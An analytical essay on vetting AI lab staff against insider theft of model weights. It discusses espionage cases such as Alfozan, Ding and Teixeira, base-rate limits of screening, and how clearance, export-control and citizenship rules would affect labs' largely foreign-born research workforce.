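Prosecutors have accused Abdulrahman Alfozan of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI, but no court has convicted him. On September 30, 2026, the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Federal agents arrested Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked there as an engineer, on October 9. The charge is illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors haven't charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets.

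OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card and said it had no indication that the man accused of bugging its conference room had improperly accessed model weights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). One of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character". A judge first kept him in jail as a flight risk, then ruled on November 24 that he could leave on a $1 million bond. His lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

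A clearance investigation would have had more to examine in Alfozan's case than in Ding's. Prosecutors said in a court filing that Alfozan had at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia and that throughout 2025 and 2026 he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project there (Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal family*). He was also listed as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh. Because any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, an initial investigation might well have kept him away from OpenAI's most sensitive work.

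Vetting might also have kept out an innocent man. Many engineers who move to the United States keep a bank account at home, invest there and hear from people who want them to come back. Alfozan told the royal in May 2026 that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested, and an ordinary employee with a good job might say the same.

Continuous vetting would probably have added little. It doesn't cover WhatsApp messages, and the public accounts of the case mention no earlier arrests or unpaid debts. OpenAI's own records revealed more, if the allegations are true. The Indian Express reports that Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The company also had camera footage of him near the room, which he had no authority to enter. But OpenAI identified a suspect only after someone found the recorder.

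Alfozan became a permanent resident in 2020 and Ding in 2021, so both men had already passed the government's criminal and security checks for residency. Their cases show that a clean result can soon become out of date, but not that a clearance would have failed, because a clearance investigation goes much deeper than those checks.

### A case that suits continuous vetting better

In 2019, the Justice Department charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with spying for Saudi Arabia by looking up information on users. Abouammo, a US citizen, allegedly began doing so a week after meeting a Saudi official in London in 2014, and received $100,000 in wire transfers and an expensive watch, according to Scripps News. A court convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah left the country before prosecutors charged him.

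If the money passed through an American bank, the bank might have reported it as suspicious, and continuous vetting could have picked up the report.

| Check | Ding | Alfozan, if the allegations are true | Abouammo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation before hiring | Foreign citizenship, but no known plan to steal | Foreign accounts, contacts and a business role | Probably little, since the alleged recruitment came later |
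| Travel records | Visits to China | Travel home | A trip to London |
| Bank reports | Nothing known | Nothing known | Possibly the wire transfers |
| The company's own records | Uploads to a personal account | Searches about executives' meetings | Look-ups of users' data |

Only the row for the company's own records has strong evidence in every column. Three cases are far too few to generalize from. They may also overstate how much a company can detect, because all three were discovered, and an insider who left no trace in the company's logs wouldn't be in the table.

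### The record among cleared people

The government has a much longer list of spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for a Defense Department research center, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related crimes. Some leaked secrets, broke export control laws or stole trade secrets for a foreign power, but most passed national defense information, usually classified, to a foreign government. Many of them had therefore presumably passed a clearance investigation.

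Among the 67 who started in 1990 or later, a larger share held no security clearance than among those who started earlier. Some of them were never examined for a clearance, so not every case in this group was a failure of the clearance system. This may matter for labs, where someone without official access might still overhear a research idea or borrow a colleague's login.

An investigation of a new employee can find a plan to spy only if the plan already exists. The ages at which people start spying suggest that it often doesn't. Of those who started since 1990, 51 percent were at least 40 at the time, compared with 24 percent in each of the two earlier periods. Someone who starts spying at 45 has often been working for twenty years. This evidence is indirect, because a 45-year-old spy may also be a new hire. Vetting can also miss a plan that does exist. Ana Montes agreed to work for Cuba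 before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, passed its vetting, and spied there for 16 years.

Continuous vetting is designed for people who change after they are hired, but some of the changes Herbig describes would be hard to see in a database:

- Sixty-eight percent of the recent group received no payment, so there was no unexplained money for a bank to report. Some were caught before anyone could pay them.
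- Money was a motive for 28 percent, down from 45 percent of those who started in the 1980s. A credit check may reveal someone who badly needs cash, but it says nothing about divided loyalties, a motive for 22 percent, or about a grudge against an employer.
- Sixty percent volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter of the group, and friends or relatives recruited the rest.

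The last point limits how much the government's intelligence files can add to a lab's own checks. Those files are most likely to contain a warning when a foreign service has approached the person being vetted, or when that person has approached an embassy that US agents are watching. They are less likely to help when the recruiter is a relative, such as a cousin.

Herbig's data cover only known cases in public sources and stop in 2015, three years before the government began continuous vetting reform. They also can't show how many would-be spies investigations turned away. So they establish that vetting misses people, but can't be used to estimate what fraction it misses.

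The later counts of continuous vetting alerts don't show whether vetting catches insiders, because they don't include how many people lost their clearances as a result or whether any of them was a spy. Withdrawing a clearance over a drunk-driving arrest may be a good decision, but it isn't evidence that the system catches people stealing secrets.

### Jack Teixeira and the colleagues who noticed

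Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems at an intelligence unit and held a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

Jack Teixeira's high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate reported hearing him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails, and the police later refused him a firearms permit because of the incident. He still got a security clearance in 2021. By the end of that year, the Defense Department said it had enrolled all its cleared staff in continuous vetting, so the system was presumably checking his records for most or all of the time he was leaking classified documents.

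His colleagues noticed warning signs that database checks couldn't detect. In September 2022, someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his supervisors told him to stop. The next month, after he asked unusually specific questions in a briefing, they told him to stop digging into intelligence he didn't need for his job. In January 2023, a colleague saw him looking at unrelated intelligence again. The Air Force inspector general reported that year that a few people in the unit knew enough to see a pattern and deliberately didn't report all of it, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. If they had reported everything, he would probably have lost his access within days, and the leak would have ended months earlier.

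Teixeira worked in a closed facility under stricter rules than any lab has adopted, and he had passed one of the government's most demanding investigations. People noticed his behavior but failed to report it. The insider threat program that the NISPOM requires is supposed to connect such observations, but it depends on people being willing to share them. An engineer at a lab may be even more reluctant to report a friend for reading about another team's project, particularly if such curiosity is normal there and the friend is likely to be innocent.

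### Why most people who fail a screen are loyal

That reluctance has some basis, because spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag innocent people.

The standard illustration comes from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A polygraph set to catch 8 of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees, even on optimistic assumptions about its accuracy. Only one in 200 people who failed would be a spy. A more lenient test would fail only about 40 loyal employees, but it would catch just 2 of the spies.

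The same calculation works for any screen. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is the number of spies the screen flags divided by the total number of people it flags. The table below applies this to the whole staff of the hypothetical lab described earlier and to the people there who can access its weights. The lab has one spy, and the screen has an 80 percent chance of flagging that person.

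| Share of loyal people flagged | Loyal people flagged out of 5,000 | Chance that a flagged person is the spy | Loyal people flagged out of 500 | Chance that a flagged person is the spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 percent | 800 | 0.1 percent | 80 | 1 percent |
| 5 percent | 250 | 0.3 percent | 25 | 3 percent |
| 1 percent | 50 | 1.6 percent | 5 | 14 percent |

Vetting the smaller group works much better, as long as the spy is in it. This is another reason to decide who needs access before choosing whom to vet. Even with a very good screen, a single flag is weak evidence. A lab that fired everyone flagged in the bottom row would lose five loyal people, or 1 percent of its most trusted staff, for an 80 percent chance of catching one spy.

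The problem is less severe for background checks than for polygraphs. An investigator finds facts, such as a hidden bank account, that the applicant can explain and others can verify. A first flag usually leads to more questions, and each round of questions can clear some of the loyal people who were flagged. The adjudicator also doesn't have to prove that anyone is a spy, because someone with large debts and a habit of lying may be a poor choice to guard secrets even if no foreign service has ever contacted them.

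Following up on a vetting concern helps only if it brings in new information. If investigators are concerned about an applicant's family in China, having three more officials review the same facts doesn't make the concern more accurate. Many of the facts that worry investigators, such as relatives abroad, debt and foreign travel, are also common among loyal employees, especially at AI labs.

The imbalance is even greater for continuous vetting. The 67 people in Herbig's recent group began spying over a 26-year period, or fewer than three a year, while alerts now run at about 400,000 a year. If spies were still that rare and every one of them set off an alert, about one alert in 150,000 would concern a spy. The true number of spies is surely higher, since some are never found, but even at a hundred times the known rate, only about one alert in 1,500 would concern a spy. The system may be useful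 for finding violent, addicted or unreliable employees, but to find spies it needs something else to show which alerts matter.

### Deterrence and other defenses

These figures count only the people a check catches, not anyone it deters. Some would-be spies may never apply for a job that requires a federal investigation, and some employees may turn down an offer to spy because they think the government is watching their bank accounts. The National Research Council accepted that even an inaccurate polygraph could deter people or get them to confess. But nobody can count the people deterred, and the same checks will put off some loyal applicants who value their privacy. Deterrence also depends on a reputation for catching people, which a run of publicized failures would weaken.

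Vetting is also rarely meant to work alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that vetting stops 30 percent of would-be thieves, access limits keep the weights from 80 percent of those who remain, and monitoring stops half of the rest. Seven percent would succeed, compared with 10 percent without vetting and 70 percent with vetting alone. The example treats the defenses as independent, but real ones aren't, because an administrator who runs the monitoring may be able to switch it off.

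Vetting is therefore especially valuable for administrators and for researchers who carry important ideas in their heads. For most other employees, the access limits in the example provide far more protection than vetting does.

A lab can also respond to a weak warning, such as unusual foreign ties, without refusing to hire the person. It could require a second person to approve their access to the weights, or review their logs more often. A mistaken flag would then inconvenience a loyal employee instead of ending their career, provided the lab kept the reason confidential and didn't use nationality as a proxy for risk. According to Constantin, Anthropic says it already combines strict vetting with access controls and monitoring for insider risks. It hasn't published results showing how much each contributes.

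### What data would settle it

DCSA could track a year's alerts from continuous vetting until each is resolved. It could then publish, without naming anyone, how many led to suspended access, a withdrawn clearance or a counterintelligence investigation, and how long each step took. The figures would show whether continuous vetting finds threats to secrets or mainly other kinds of misconduct.

It is harder to find out whether adjudicators can tell spies from loyal people before any theft. Researchers could take the files of known insiders as they stood a year before each began spying, remove anything that identified them, and mix them with the files of similar employees who never came under suspicion. Adjudicators would then decide whom to refuse without knowing which files were which. If they refused 12 of 20 insiders and 200 of 2,000 others, vetting would catch 60 percent of insiders with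 a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and a lab could use those rates in a calculation like the one above. Some of the others might be uncaught spies, but if spies are as rare as they seem, this would barely change the result.

Labs most need to know how much government vetting would add to their own checks. To find out, several labs could finish their private checks and then send DCSA the names of consenting employees with access to weights. The agency would report only how many of those employees had a serious warning in government files that the private check had missed. If it found none among a few thousand people, labs would do better to spend the effort on monitoring. If it found even two or three warnings that proved accurate, the case for government vetting would be much stronger than the public record can make it now.

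## What citizenship rules would do to the labs' workforce

Only US citizens can get security clearances, and a large share of the researchers in American AI come from other countries. If the government treated model weights as classified information, labs would have to take many of these people off their main projects. Other defense rules would exclude fewer people or none.

### Who may see what

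Under the NISPOM, a non-citizen can at most get a Limited Access Authorization, and only in rare cases. The person must have an unusual skill that a specific government contract urgently needs, and there must be no suitable citizen readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and excludes nuclear weapons data, intelligence, and anything the US government wouldn't release to the person's country. Investigators must also be able to check the past ten years of the person's life, which they can hardly do in China. For a Chinese engineer, these conditions amount to a ban, even after many years as a US permanent resident.

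Naturalized citizens and Americans with a second nationality can hold any clearance. Adjudicators look at their foreign ties under two guidelines. Foreign influence covers relatives, friends and money abroad that someone could use to pressure the applicant. Foreign preference covers acts that suggest the applicant favors another country, such as taking a post in its government. A second citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself, though concealing it might.

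CUI has no general citizenship bar. SP 800-171 tells a firm to screen people before they see CUI but doesn't mention nationality. But an agency can mark particular information as closed to non-citizens, and some categories, such as data on naval reactors, normally carry that limit. Export-controlled technical data is another category of CUI, and export law determines which foreigners may see it.

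Export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export." The Commerce Department goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an Iranian who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Under its rules for military technology, known as ITAR, the State Department counts every citizenship the person has ever held. Both departments exempt US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum.

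Because of this exemption, a person can be ineligible for a clearance but not restricted by the deemed-export rules. Linwei Ding was a permanent resident when he stole Google's trade secrets. He couldn't have held a clearance, but the deemed-export rules would have treated him like a U.S. citizen.

A lab generally can't adopt a citizens-only policy on its own. Federal law bars most employers from rejecting permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires them to.

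### How many people a rule would affect

The labs don't publish how many of their employees are non-citizens. Researchers who study the question mostly rely on where people went to college, which is easier to find out than their nationality:

- Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.
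- Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, followed the careers of 1,757 people with AI doctorates from top US programs. Over half had gone to college abroad, and almost 30 percent had done so in lower-income Asian countries, mainly China and India. Immigrants were more likely than other graduates to join top AI firms.
- Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Among those working at US institutions, 31 percent had gone to college in the United States and 27 percent in China.
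- Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 US companies on a Forbes list of top AI startups had an immigrant founder.

None of these figures measures citizenship. Someone who went to college in Beijing may have since become an American, and a Chinese citizen may have studied in Boston. The share of non-citizens at the labs is probably well below 70 percent, but outsiders can't tell how far below. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports only that "many" of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals.

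Another pair of published figures looks too high when combined. Just Security, citing a talent tracker, reports that 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences went to college in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. If both figures described the same group, 27 percent of all the authors would be China-educated people at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang put the US share of authors at 42 percent in 2022. If that share has stayed about the same, almost two-thirds of authors at US institutions would have gone to college in China, up from 27 percent in 2019. Such a large rise in five years is hard to believe, especially as Sheehan and Zhuang found signs that more Chinese researchers were staying home.

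### The letter of June 12

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of the same model with more safeguards. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company would need a license to give either one to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and could face criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply.

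Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the order as covering all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its foreign staff lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped to build. If Lutnick was using "foreign person" as the export regulations define it, employees with green cards could have kept using the models, but it isn't clear that anyone read the letter that way.

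Anthropic understood that the order came after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a bypass the company considered minor. The order wasn't a response to a theft, but Insurance Journal (2026) reported that it came amid growing concern in Washington about insiders at AI companies. The same week, Senator Jim Banks asked officials to consider how to protect model weights from China.

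The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

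On June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but his letter didn't mention Fable 5. For the next few days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could apparently work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

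According to a report in The Information, summarized by Just Security, officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the president's June 2 order. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully for hiring the best people from anywhere. No text of the proposal is public, so it isn't known whether it would have exempted permanent residents.

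### Pressure from abroad

Supporters of exclusion can argue that a foreign state is able to force even a loyal researcher to help it. Anna Puglisi, previously the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told a Senate hearing in February 2025 that China's laws let the state compel its citizens to share information regardless of who owns it (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). A researcher with parents in China also has to think about what might happen to them if he refuses.

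This is a serious argument because vetting can't detect a threat that nobody has made yet, and a lab can't protect an employee's family in another country. But citizenship is a rough guide to who is vulnerable. A citizenship rule would admit an American whose parents live in Shanghai and exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family had moved to California. Puglisi herself opposed both "closing our eyes" and "closing our doors", and said either would only benefit China.

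Supporters can also point to the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have found enough qualified citizens for decades. Three of the Energy Department's laboratories ban nationals of adversary countries, according to Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the department's science programs in the first Trump administration.

The nuclear weapons program relied on immigrants at the start, though. At the hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who both worked on the Manhattan Project, came from enemy countries. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. The Soviet spies at Los Alamos included both Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. The job markets also differ, because a warhead designer has few employers to choose from, while an AI researcher whom an American lab excludes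 can join a competitor abroad.

### What exclusion would cost

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The best evidence on this comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, whose 2019 sample included 100 researchers who had gone to college in China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones, and 3 were in other countries.

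Most of them stayed through visa delays, travel bans and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed. This suggests that researchers will put up with a lot of suspicion, and probably with vetting too. But they could still do the work they came for, and a researcher who isn't allowed to use the lab's best model has much less reason to stay. Even a company's tone may be enough to make some leave. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) quotes a researcher who left Anthropic and objected to its "anti-China statements".

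A few departures can also matter a lot. One of the ten who went back, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. And counts of departures exclude people who never come. Chinese institutions' share of the conference's authors rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the US share fell from 59 percent to 42 percent.

These drawbacks are hard to weigh against the security benefit of excluding non-citizens, because no public study seems to compare how often citizens and non-citizens with similar access steal secrets. Herbig's study of spies covers only Americans, so it can't provide that comparison.

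Suppose that 200 of the 500 people who can reach a lab's weights are non-citizens, and that one of the 500 is a thief. If everyone is equally likely to be the thief, excluding non-citizens removes the thief 40 percent of the time. If each non-citizen is ten times as likely to be the thief as each citizen, the figure rises to 87 percent. Even then, each person excluded would have only about a one in 230 chance of being the thief, so a citizenship rule could remove most of the risk while excluding almost entirely innocent people.

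How much a citizenship rule would hurt a lab depends heavily on what the rule covers. RAND recommended that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights at SL3, and a lab could probably find 20 citizens for those jobs without losing much. The June order covered any use of the models, which nearly every researcher needs. If excluding non-citizens makes sense anywhere at the labs, it is in the small group with access to raw weights.

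### Vetting by risk

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel, who have studied how export law applies to AI models, proposed in Just Security that each lab instead have a technology control plan like those defense and semiconductor firms already use. The Commerce Department's guidance lists six elements for such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

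Vetting would be stricter for people with more sensitive access. Khawam and Schnabel take their main test from ITAR, under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from military technology. Some companies may instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties.

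They would also have labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. A defense contractor can record who opened a controlled file, but a model might produce controlled information that was never in any file, for example when an engineer tests whether it can help design a weapon. That response could be a deemed export if the engineer is a foreign person, even if the model isn't controlled.

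For people who still needed licenses, the lab would apply separately for each person and keep them away from the controlled work while the application was pending. The Commerce Department's rules have exceptions that cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but none comparable for Chinese nationals, and ITAR policy is to refuse them licenses. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore bar Chinese nationals from certain weapons-related tests but not from working with models in general.

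The plan is much better than a blanket ban. One weakness is that most Chinese researchers visit their parents and call them regularly, which counts as substantive contact with China, and ITAR presumes that such contact creates a risk. Unless a lab distinguishes family visits from, say, paid work for a Chinese ministry, the test could exclude almost the same people as a nationality rule. The test would still be fairer to researchers from most other countries, whose ties at home are less worrying.

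The other is that a plan for foreign persons, in the legal sense, doesn't cover permanent residents or citizens, so it wouldn't have covered Ding. A lab should apply the same vetting to everyone with the same access, which Khawam and Schnabel's principle of matching scrutiny to potential harm would support. Logging is probably the most reliable part of the plan because it works the same way for everyone. It would also catch people whose loyalties or circumstances changed after vetting.

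### How the national laboratories do it

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies have. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Tom Cotton said about 8,000 of the 40,000 foreign visitors to the laboratories in the most recent year with data were Chinese or Russian scientists.

Each laboratory has counterintelligence officers who screen employees and track their travel and foreign contacts. The department also rates emerging technologies by risk and applies stricter controls to the riskier ones. Dabbar said this generally worked quite well, but that the main problem was who could approve a visit. When he was in office, work with China had to be approved at his level. He had since heard that officials had delegated many of these approvals to the laboratories, where a Chinese employee might be able to recommend a group of visitors from China.

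He wanted senior officials to approve every hire, visit and meeting involving countries of risk, with no power to delegate. One official deciding on all 8,000 scientists in a year would have to make 32 decisions every working day, too many to study with care. He also supported a bill that would have banned scientists from adversary countries unless the Energy Secretary granted a waiver. The Senate's intelligence committee had approved it 17 to 0 the year before, but it didn't become law.

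Both the present rules and the bill require someone to review individual cases. The main change under the bill is that a scientist would stay out until that review happened. That might be right for a weapons laboratory, but at an AI lab, a backlog in Washington could leave engineers idle for months.

The hearing didn't establish how much the 8,000 visitors had stolen. Dabbar said his team had found people at the laboratories working for China, including on "joint nuclear weapons work", but he gave no details. Heinrich complained that he couldn't properly answer such testimony in public. The 8,000 figure counts people with some access to a laboratory, and many of the laboratories do open research in fields such as astrophysics.

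AI labs could copy the Energy Department, which bans citizens of adversary countries from three sites and reviews them individually elsewhere. A frontier lab would first have to separate its most sensitive work, which tends to happen in the same offices as everything else. It also has no counterintelligence office with access to the government's secret files, unless it gets help under the June 2026 memorandum.

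### One team under seven rules

A hypothetical team of 20 people works directly with a model's weights. Seven are US-born citizens and three are naturalized. Four are permanent residents: two Chinese citizens, one Indian and one Briton. Six have temporary visas: two Chinese citizens, two Indians, one Briton and one Canadian. The table assumes that each rule applies to the weights.

| Rule | Can do the work | Need special permission or must leave |
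|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | 10, once cleared | 10, with almost no chance for the four Chinese citizens |
| CUI with no special limit | 20 | 0 |
| CUI closed to non-citizens | 10 | 10 |
| Export license for every foreign person, as in the June letter | 14 | 6 |
| Export license with exceptions for partner countries | Up to 18 | At least 2 |
| Ban on adversary nationals, with waivers | 16, if the ban covers permanent residents | 4 |
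| Khawam and Schnabel's vetting | 20, if all pass | Anyone whose contacts or conduct raise concerns |

Depending on the rule, the lab could lose half the team or nobody. The rules conflict most clearly over the two Chinese permanent residents, whom export law would treat as Americans but an adversary ban might treat as the main danger. A naturalized citizen with a brother in the Chinese government would pass every rule based only on status. A clearance investigation or Khawam and Schnabel's vetting could find the connection, if the lab vetted citizens too.

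### What would settle the dispute

Labs already have to check whether each new employee may work in the United States, so they know roughly who is a citizen, a permanent resident or a visa holder. They could tell the government how many people in each group can use unreleased models and how many can copy weights, without naming anyone. Those counts would show how many people a rule limited to raw weights would affect.

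The Energy Department could then compare confirmed thefts per thousand people among foreign visitors and American staff with similar access. It would have to count only cases found by methods it used equally on both groups, because investigators who watch Chinese scientists more closely will find more thefts among them even if the true rates are the same. At one confirmed case per thousand people a year, 8,000 visitors would produce about eight cases annually, enough within a few years to reveal a tenfold difference between the groups but not a small one.

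The June order is also a modest test of whether restrictions drive people away. Anthropic could compare how many foreign employees resigned in the year before the order and the year after, do the same for employees who are citizens, and find out where those who left went. The order lasted only 18 days, and foreign staff at other labs were worried too, so the result would probably understate the effect of a permanent ban.

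If foreign nationals stole about as often as citizens, there would be little reason to exclude them from anything. If they stole ten times as often and few would resign over a restriction, labs could reasonably reserve access to raw weights for citizens and let everyone else use the models under monitoring. Banning foreign nationals from all use would need much stronger evidence, because it would also remove those who help build the models.
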